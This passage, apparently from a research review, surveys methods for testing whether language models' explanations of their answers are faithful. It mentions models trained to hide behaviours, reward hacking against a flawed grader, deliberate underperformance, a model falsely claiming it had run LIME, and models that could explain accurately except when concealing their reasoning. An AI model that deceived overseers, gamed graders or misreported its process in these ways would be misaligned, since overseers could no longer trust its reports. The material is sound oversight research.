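The release contains only 340 unfaithful chains, so researchers who need more often create artificial ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether two kinds of artificial example resemble the ones that specialists labelled. They trained probes to recognise the artificial examples from a model's activations, then applied the probes to the labelled chains. If the artificial and labelled examples have something in common in those activations, the probes should work on the labelled chains too.

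For the first kind, they gave a model the correct answer and told it to write convincing reasoning for it. They compared this with problems the model had solved by itself. Probes could tell the two apart in all seven models tested, but failed on the specialists' labels. For Llama, the average AUROC across layers was 0.431 on wrong answers and 0.557 on right ones, and neither was reliably better than guessing.

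The second kind came from giving the model hints. When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers asked again and suggested the correct answer, then kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. Llama's probes, trained on mathematics problems, had an average AUROC of 0.616 on labelled chains with wrong answers, which was unlikely to be chance. Qwen's did no better than guessing. When the hints were in logic questions instead, only Qwen's probes showed any sign of working.

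Llama's probes worked on wrong answers, which is odd because every hint-induced chain ends in a right answer. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that, in both cases, the written reasoning may not have produced the answer the model would have reached by itself. They offer this only as an interpretation, since nobody knows what produced the answers in the labelled chains.

Many of the switches in the hint-induced examples may have been luck, because Llama solved 59% of the same problems when it tried them once more without a hint. For the 47 problems that it failed on two further attempts, the average AUROC was similar, at 0.596, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

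Angdembay and colleagues advise researchers to compare artificial examples with labelled ones before substituting the artificial ones. This is sensible if the labels are right. But researchers who give a model an answer and tell it to justify that answer know much more about where the reasoning came from than a specialist can learn by reading it. If a probe works on those examples and fails on the specialists' labels, errors in the labels could explain the failure.

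## Models whose reasons are known in advance

Researchers could check a test of faithfulness if they knew, before looking at the explanation, why a model gave its answer. Otherwise, they can only compare tests with each other or with human labels. For example, the two measures that Dhaini and colleagues used gave opposite results on 48% of explanations for ECQA questions, averaged over four models, and there was no way to tell from the data which measure was right.

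Some researchers edit or train a model to answer for a particular reason, then score explanations against that reason. This is the strongest kind of explanation data, because the researchers know the reason from what they did to the model rather than from how its text reads.

### Two models with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used edited models to test faithfulness metrics. In one example, two copies of a model both answer that Paris is not the capital of France, but one was edited to make Berlin the capital and the other to make it London. "The capital of France is Berlin" is therefore a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer but not the second's, and the reverse is true of the explanation that names London.

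Both explanations are false, support the same answer and have nearly the same wording. A metric therefore can't tell them apart by the correctness of the answer or the quality of the argument, which an LLM judge might rely on.

Zaman and Srivastava call their measure causal diagnosticity. It is the share of pairs in which a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

D(F) = (1/N) × Σ 1[F(Mᵢ, uᵢ) > F(Mᵢ, vᵢ)]

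Here F is the metric, N is the number of pairs and Mᵢ is an edited model. The explanation uᵢ matches the edit and vᵢ does not. The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If a metric ranked the faithful explanation higher in 110 of 200 pairs, lower in 80 and equal in 10, its diagnosticity would be 110/200 = 0.55, compared with about 0.5 for random scores.

The researchers tested seven metrics with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on four tasks: fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions. They applied CC-SHAP both to chains of thought and to explanations given after the answer. The table summarises each metric's eight scores, one for each model on each task.

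| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Reworded reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Added mistake | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning cut short | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Inserted word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

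The last two metrics score far below chance, mostly because they give only a pass or a fail. Two explanations often get the same result, and the formula gives no credit for a tie. When Zaman and Srivastava made the dots test pass-or-fail, its score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

That explanation does not apply to the graded metrics, and most of their scores are close to 0.5. Rewording was the most consistent, with scores statistically significantly above chance in five of the eight cases. No metric achieved this on the questions that need several steps. On fact-checking, the dots test scored 0.82 for Qwen but 0.28 for Gemma. Yet the paper's abstract ranks it best overall, which is hard to reconcile with these averages, so the order of the metrics is less certain than their generally weak performance. Using larger versions of Qwen, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, did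 not consistently improve the scores.

### Whether the edits worked

A low score could also mean that the answer key is wrong. In the main tests, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by putting the false fact in its prompt, and they used prepared explanations instead of ones the edited model had written. To check the edits, they measured how often the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable text for the model than the unfaithful one. It was nearly always more predictable on fact-checking, but on analogies it was more predictable less than half the time. CC-SHAP's 0.94, the best score in the table, comes from the analogies, so that score may reflect agreement with a faulty key.

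They also repeated the tests on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 across metrics, which they take as a sign that the choice of method matters little. But scores on the two pass-or-fail metrics were close to zero both times, which alone produces a high correlation. For fact-checking, the correlation among the other scores is about −0.4, and the score on the dots test drops from 0.82 to 0.46.

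Other research suggests that both kinds of edit are shallow. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model given a false fact handles it like its other knowledge, by checking whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements. One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had absorbed it should use the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven.

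Prompting passed the first check, but the models often stopped asserting the fact under pressure, and their activations still represented it as false. A recent method for editing weights did poorly on all three checks. Training the model on tens of thousands of invented documents that treat the fact as true worked best, but the results were still fragile for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

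Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an ordinary Qwen3-8B goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always names the prompt as its source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in its activations. If the edited models in the Paris example work the same way, one of them denies the claim because the prompt says the capital is Berlin, not because it believes this. The explanation that names Berlin is still closer to the truth than the one that names London, but it omits the model's reliance on the prompt.

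Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt. With 10,000 training facts, it acted on new false facts without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%. Such a model could supply thousands of installed reasons without separate training for each, though it gave up its new beliefs more easily than models trained on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt, but they warn that this makes their measure harder to trust, because a model can learn to leave out where a fact came from without believing it.

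### Preferences installed by training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, installed preferences instead of facts, and measured how well each one had taken. They invented 100 scenarios in which a character makes one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher total

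U = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is the option's rescaled value for it. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −50 for floor area, and the other attributes are equal. A bright, large condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 40 = 32. A darker, much smaller one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth takes the smaller one. Because the weights are random, common sense is no help in guessing them.

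The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and worked out which weights best fitted those choices. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, so that the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the learned ones.

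| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show how accurate a model could be by guessing what people usually want. The trained models' reports were much more accurate, but their correlation of 0.54 with the weights means they account for only about 29% of the variation.

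For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement also extended to 100 new characters for which nobody had installed preferences, so the models chose according to their existing assumptions about what such characters would want. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the study's best evidence that the results apply beyond installed reasons, though the task was still to weigh five listed attributes.

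An accurate report doesn't show that the model examined its own decision. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may have taught the models to describe themselves correctly as a side effect.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a test can easily miss this difference. In earlier experiments, Anthropic's Claude models could sometimes tell when researchers had altered their activations to represent a concept. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four openly available models often reported that someone had altered their activations in these cases too. The models seem to have detected something unusual without identifying its cause.

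### When reports become accurate

If a model's description of itself is separate from the process that makes its choices, training could change one without the other. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau observed this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) when they repeated the preference training on Qwen3 models. The table shows how closely the 32-billion-parameter model's choices followed the intended weights and how closely its reports matched its choices.

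| Training steps | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model had mostly learned the preferences but could hardly report them. Its reports then became accurate without any training on reports. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices about as well but never learned to report their preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences. A model can therefore perform a task well without being able to explain how it does so.

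Atkinson and colleagues distinguish between accurate and grounded reports. A report is grounded if the decision process itself causes it, so a model that had memorised a correct description of its preferences would be accurate but not grounded. To look for grounding, they built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported them accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

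Further evidence came from switching on only the weights that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same share of the effect, which suggests that they used some of the same mechanisms to choose and to report.

The measure can't yet certify that an individual explanation is accurate, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Also, all the accurate models started from the version with 3,000 steps of training and all the inaccurate ones from the version with 1,000, so some of the difference in scores could come from the extra training. The method is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it could in principle work where nobody knows the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues caution that they have tested it only on simple preferences.

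### Interventions as the answer key

Researchers can also leave a model's reasons as they are and measure whether its answer changes when they alter its activations or its input. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements as training data. In one task, a model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, for instance from France to Italy. In another, they remove a line such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question and record whether the model changes its answer.

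Each result became a short explanation, for example that the output would change to a particular word. Li and colleagues trained models to produce these explanations for Qwen3-8B and tested the trained models on new cases. The table shows how often an explanation correctly stated both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
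|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training on measured effects, Qwen reported that the hint made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that it did in about half. The training corrected much of the omission that hint tests reveal. Llama had the same kind of training data but did worse, which suggests that Qwen's own activations gave it useful information about itself.

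These explanations cover only the effects of the interventions used to produce them. A correct report of a hint's effect does not show how the model would have answered the question without the hint, or why. Training also changes the model, so strictly speaking, the trained Qwen's explanations describe the original Qwen rather than the trained one. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

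A third set of their data shows why measured effects make a better answer key than written descriptions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its internal features, using labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. The trained model's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43. Scoring the model only by its agreement with the labels would have counted some of its improvements as mistakes.

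In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, most with one known habit each, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its habit when asked.

The adapter also worked on models with other kinds of hidden behaviour. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to confess, an automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. But the adapter's reports can be incomplete or false. One model had learned 52 habits that all served to win high scores from a flawed grading system. The adapter revealed 16 of the habits but never revealed their shared aim. In another test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from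 two models that underperformed on purpose, but also in 15.8% of responses from similar models that didn't.

### From installed reasons to ordinary ones

The results of all these experiments apply most directly to models that researchers have altered, and an installed reason may differ from one that a model picks up in normal training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained to have a false belief, a bad habit or a secret word. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web text. The differences revealed the topic of the training. Given these differences, an automated investigator identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only chat with the models.

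A reason that leaves such a strong mark may be unusually easy for a model to report and for a probe to find. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the mark, but the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a reason they are sure the model has and one that resembles what models learn in ordinary training.

Shenoy and colleagues measured part of the gap directly. When they added one of two hidden behaviours to a model after training the adapter, 22% or 26% of the model's responses disclosed it, depending on the behaviour. When the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter, the rates were 8% and 10%. This second case is closer to studying what an existing model learned before anyone began to examine it. Its rates were still well above the 0% without an adapter, so some of the ability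 carried over.

Causes other than the installed one can also affect a model's choices. The preferences that Plunkett and colleagues installed explain about 70% to 75% of the variation in the weights the models actually used. Common-sense preferences left over from earlier training may explain some of the rest. The researchers accounted for this by scoring the models' reports against the weights the models used instead of the intended ones. But they estimated weights for only the five attributes, so if a model also favoured whichever option came first, neither the estimates nor the report would show it.

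Removing one cue at a time can also miss causes when either of two cues is enough to support a prediction. In an example from Delaunay (2026), *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removing one such cue lowers the model's probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, which would suggest that neither cue matters much. Delaunay also planted rules with a known structure in the test data and tried a method that uses the log odds instead of the probability. It was better at recovering rules in which either cue is enough, but worse at recovering rules that need both. Even when researchers know the rule, a low score may therefore come from how they measure influence rather than from a bad explanation.

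Installed reasons are most informative when a method fails on them. If a metric can't distinguish Berlin from London when the edit has clearly worked, there is little reason to trust it on a medical diagnosis, where there are more causes and nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Success is weaker evidence, because the installed reason is usually single, simple and easy to put into words. A developer who wanted to rely on a method that had passed could test it on several kinds of installed reason, including pairs that act together, and check each time that the model uses them.

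## Prediction: whether explanations help forecast a model's behaviour

Installing a reason alters the model, so researchers need a different test for explanations of ordinary models. They can check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Nobody can observe the reasons behind a model's diagnosis of heart disease, but anyone with access to the model can describe a slightly different patient and see whether the diagnosis changes.

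Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's behaviour. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and its explanation cites chest pain during exercise. An observer who believes the explanation would expect a different answer for a similar patient without the pain, and the model's answer for that patient shows whether the observer was right.

### Measuring the gain

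An observer can often predict the second answer without an explanation, because models usually give similar patients the same diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues therefore have observers predict twice, once with the explanation and once without it. Both times, the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, or counterfactual. The normalised simulatability gain is

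gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, so the explanation has closed a third of the gap to perfect prediction. A rise from 90% to 95% is only five points but closes half of the gap. A negative gain means that observers did better without the explanation.

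The result also depends on how close the counterfactuals are to the original question. If they are too far from it, the observer needs information that wasn't needed to explain the original answer. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier research, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The counterfactual question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

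Artificial changes can also produce impossible cases. An earlier method turned one breast cancer record into a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Mayne and colleagues avoided this in six of their seven datasets by pairing real records that differ in at most two features. Those six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employee resignations. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, and every question had two possible answers.

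Hint tests depend on planted cues, which newer models rarely follow, so Mayne and colleagues wanted a test that would keep working as models improve. In their test, eighteen models answered questions and explained their answers, and five models acted as observers.

### Results for 18 models

Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with gains ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

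| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

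Larger Qwen models had larger gains, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Giving models more time to reason had little effect. For the Qwen models, the explanations in the final response helped observers more than the chains of thought did, although the explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722. Observers may have struggled to find the important factors in the longer text.

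Explanations can help observers predict a model's answers even when many of those answers are wrong. Gemma 3 4B's explanations improved observers' predictions more than any other model's did, but the model averaged only 52.6% correct on the six datasets with known answers, where random guessing would average 50%.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was less than half that, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

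### Whether the model's own explanation matters

Any sensible discussion of a patient, whatever its source, might help an observer predict a model's behaviour. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, and the replacements produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%. Within each family, the gain from the models' own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger.

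In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 emphasized that she had joined recently, while Claude emphasized that her pay was low for her age and education. In the counterfactual, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they were given that model's explanation, and wrongly when they were given the other model's.

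Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Models' access to their own chain of thought can't fully explain this advantage, because the Gemma 3 models also had it and don't produce a separate chain of thought.

However, the replacement explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so a model given only the question and the answer could provide most of the benefit. This is plausible if models tend to use similar factors, such as blood sugar in diabetes, because one model could then predict another's reasons.

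Explanations also reduced the observers' tendency to predict changes that did not happen. When a model kept its original answer, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash predicted well without explanations and gained only about five points from them, while the three weaker observers gained 11 or 12.

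### Explanations that pointed the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models they list. Some observers might have been wrong without the explanation, so it may not have caused every error.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, and explained that staying on course is "generally preferred over swerving" into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

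The principle of inaction would have led to the barrier in both versions, but GPT-5.2 chose the outcome in which the men died each time, so the victims' sex accounts for its choices better than the principle does. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after citing a similar principle. One pair of answers could be a coincidence, but neither explanation gave a reader reason to expect the reversal.

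In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education. Its explanation for the first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status.

Across the income dataset, though, misleading explanations were about as common when race changed as when it didn't. On the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when the patient's radiation therapy changed. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used medical and economic factors, and were not systematically hiding social bias.

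The gains also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%, so its explanations made observers worse at predicting its choices. Two models tested on questions about social stereotypes also had small gains, of 2.9% and 9.4%. Explanations may be less informative on ethical subjects, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

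### Predictions by people

The observers in these experiments were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people. They took yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and changed them in seven ways. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

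The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With roughly 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may come from considering the same question a second time.

The volunteers' comments show that explanations helped those who found a rule in them that applied directly to the new question. Others relied on a persuasive detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation leading someone to abandon a correct prediction.

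The wording of the follow-up questions also mattered. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by six points when the follow-up question added a relevant fact, but lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up question.

Language models gained much more than people from the same kinds of explanation, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could apparently decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Mayne and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that explanations help language models predict other models, but much weaker evidence that they help people do so.

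### Explanations that name a change

An explanation contains a prediction if it names a change to the input that would reverse the model's answer. Researchers can test the prediction by making the change and asking the model again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each model classified a film review or a pair of sentences from e-SNLI. It then tried to reverse its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and classified the edited version. The researchers measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that reversed the answer.

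Larger models did much better. The flip rate rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, across models from about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Larger models also more often edited words that people had highlighted as evidence.

When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched human highlights better, but the flip rate fell. The researchers suggest that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision. A prompt can therefore make an explanation look more reasonable while making it less informative about the model.

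A model could achieve a high flip rate without being able to identify the reasons for its original verdicts. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" in a film review could reverse a verdict that had depended on another sentence, and almost any capable writer would think of that edit. Comparing each model's edits with another model's edits of the same text would help separate the ability to identify its own reasons from general skill at rewriting.

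In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations with external methods on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, a model might decide that a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are different cameras and explain that changing "D850" to "D750" would make them match.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. When explanations changed whole fields, such as a product's name, the changes proposed by external methods reversed the model's answer in 82% to 100% of cases, compared with 63% to 81% for changes the models proposed themselves. The gap was smaller when explanations changed individual words.

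The comparison favours the external methods because they can query the model many times. One of them, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer changes, so its design guarantees a perfect score. A self-explanation gets only one attempt but takes far less computation. Teofili and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses the model's own explanations to decide which changes to try first. It performed about as well as the external methods while the model processed roughly 10 to 100 times less text.

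The researchers also asked the models how they had produced their explanations. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, an established highlighting method, and gave its formulas, but some of its responses called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and acknowledged that it had not run LIME. Llama's accounts varied from one record to the next. A user who asks a model how it produced an explanation could therefore receive a second unreliable explanation.

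### Descriptions of neurons

Researchers also use prediction to grade descriptions of a model's internal parts. For each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated the neuron and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to estimate how active the neuron would be at each point in a text. The description's score was the correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

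A description can predict when a neuron is active without capturing what the neuron does to the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a more demanding score that OpenAI also used:

ablation score = 1 − D_simulated / D_average

D_simulated is how much the model's output changes when researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones. D_average is how much the output changes when they use the neuron's average activation everywhere instead. If these are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. This test takes a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

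In one layer the average score was 0.147, and fewer than 1% of all the neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even these high-scoring descriptions describe only a correlation, which might not hold in unusual text. The descriptions also leave out the neuron's effects on later parts of the model. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

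Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They collected sentences that fit each description and sentences that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the text that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

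High scores could hide such errors because of how OpenAI chose its test passages. Each score used the five passages that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The top five passages would all contain "2000", so the mistake would show only if a random passage contained "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about 2001.

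Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that affect the model's answers. For example, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones. The effect was much larger for neurons chosen by their measured response to the relevant words, though it took hundreds of them to change the model's behaviour.

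Many of the descriptions are also vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether this covers pasta, cheese or both, so two people could test the same description and get different results. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for such explanations.

### Descriptions of learned features

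A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. OpenAI therefore also searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain, and the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Some of this increase is expected, because the search selected combinations for their high scores.

Researchers now often describe features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) came with public code and feature descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses three common ways to grade such descriptions:

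- In simulation, a language model reads the description and estimates how strongly each text activates the feature.
- In detection, it decides which texts activate the feature at all.
- In fuzzing, it sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

The study found that choices in the grading pipeline accounted for most of the variation in scores. A score of 0.8 from one team may therefore not be comparable with 0.8 from another.

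Easy test examples remain a problem because a description can pass them even if it is too broad. If a feature responds to French cities, the description "place names" will easily distinguish its texts from random ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes harder examples, in which a similar feature is active but the one under test is not. It also has two models write descriptions and test each other's. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model write near misses, such as prompts about Belgian cities, that should not activate the feature.

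Newer tests also check how a feature affects the model's output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) amplifies a feature while the model writes, then compares the result with text written while random features are amplified. A good description of the feature should make it possible to pick out the text it influenced. This addresses the gap that OpenAI acknowledged in 2023, since a feature that is active when a topic appears might have no effect on what the model writes.

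The grading methods still need testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 19 methods in a single framework and applied two basic checks for how scores respond to missing or extra labels. Most of the common measures failed at least one check, including OpenAI's mix of top and random passages. AUROC also failed, although researchers still use it to grade detection. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports shortcuts in the structure of grading data. If a grader can score well without using the description, a high score is not evidence that the description is right.

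### Whether a predictive explanation is faithful

Mayne and colleagues treat prediction as a measure of faithfulness. They compare an explanation to the simple models that LIME builds, which imitate a complicated model on inputs close to the original. Researchers judge a simple model by how well it predicts the complicated one, and users mainly want to know how the complicated model will treat similar cases. If an explanation reliably lets them predict this, it has captured something real about the model's decisions.

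A wrong explanation can also predict a model's behaviour well. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in every patient who takes a certain drug, but its explanations give age as the reason. If 95% of patients over 60 take the drug and 95% of younger patients don't, an observer who believes the explanations will predict 95% of the diagnoses correctly. If observers were right 70% of the time without the explanations, they gain 0.25 out of a possible 0.30, or 83%, even though age had no effect on any diagnosis.

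Using real records makes this mistake harder to detect, because features that go together in patients also tend to change together in the counterfactuals. Changing the drug alone would reveal the true cause, but changing one feature at a time produced the impossible breast cancer patient. Researchers could use both kinds of counterfactual and interpret the artificial ones more cautiously.

A faithful explanation can also fail to improve predictions. In a dilemma where both outcomes killed five people, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen the first option "arbitrarily". If so, the explanation was faithful, but an observer could only guess what the model would choose next. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't assess such explanations unless researchers ask the model the same question many times.

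Hong and Roth make the more limited claim that explanations can improve predictions while being persuasive or invented after the fact, and they say their results don't show faithfulness. This seems the safer reading. A model's own explanations improve predictions more than another model's do, which is evidence that they contain some information about the model, but the advantage is only a few points. Where researchers have installed a model's preferences, they can test its reports more directly by comparing them with the weights it actually uses.

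The results also come from models with no obvious incentive to mislead. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would remain informative if a model were trying to conceal its reasoning. Such a model could still achieve a high average gain by explaining itself accurately in most cases and giving a false account only when it had reasoning to conceal.

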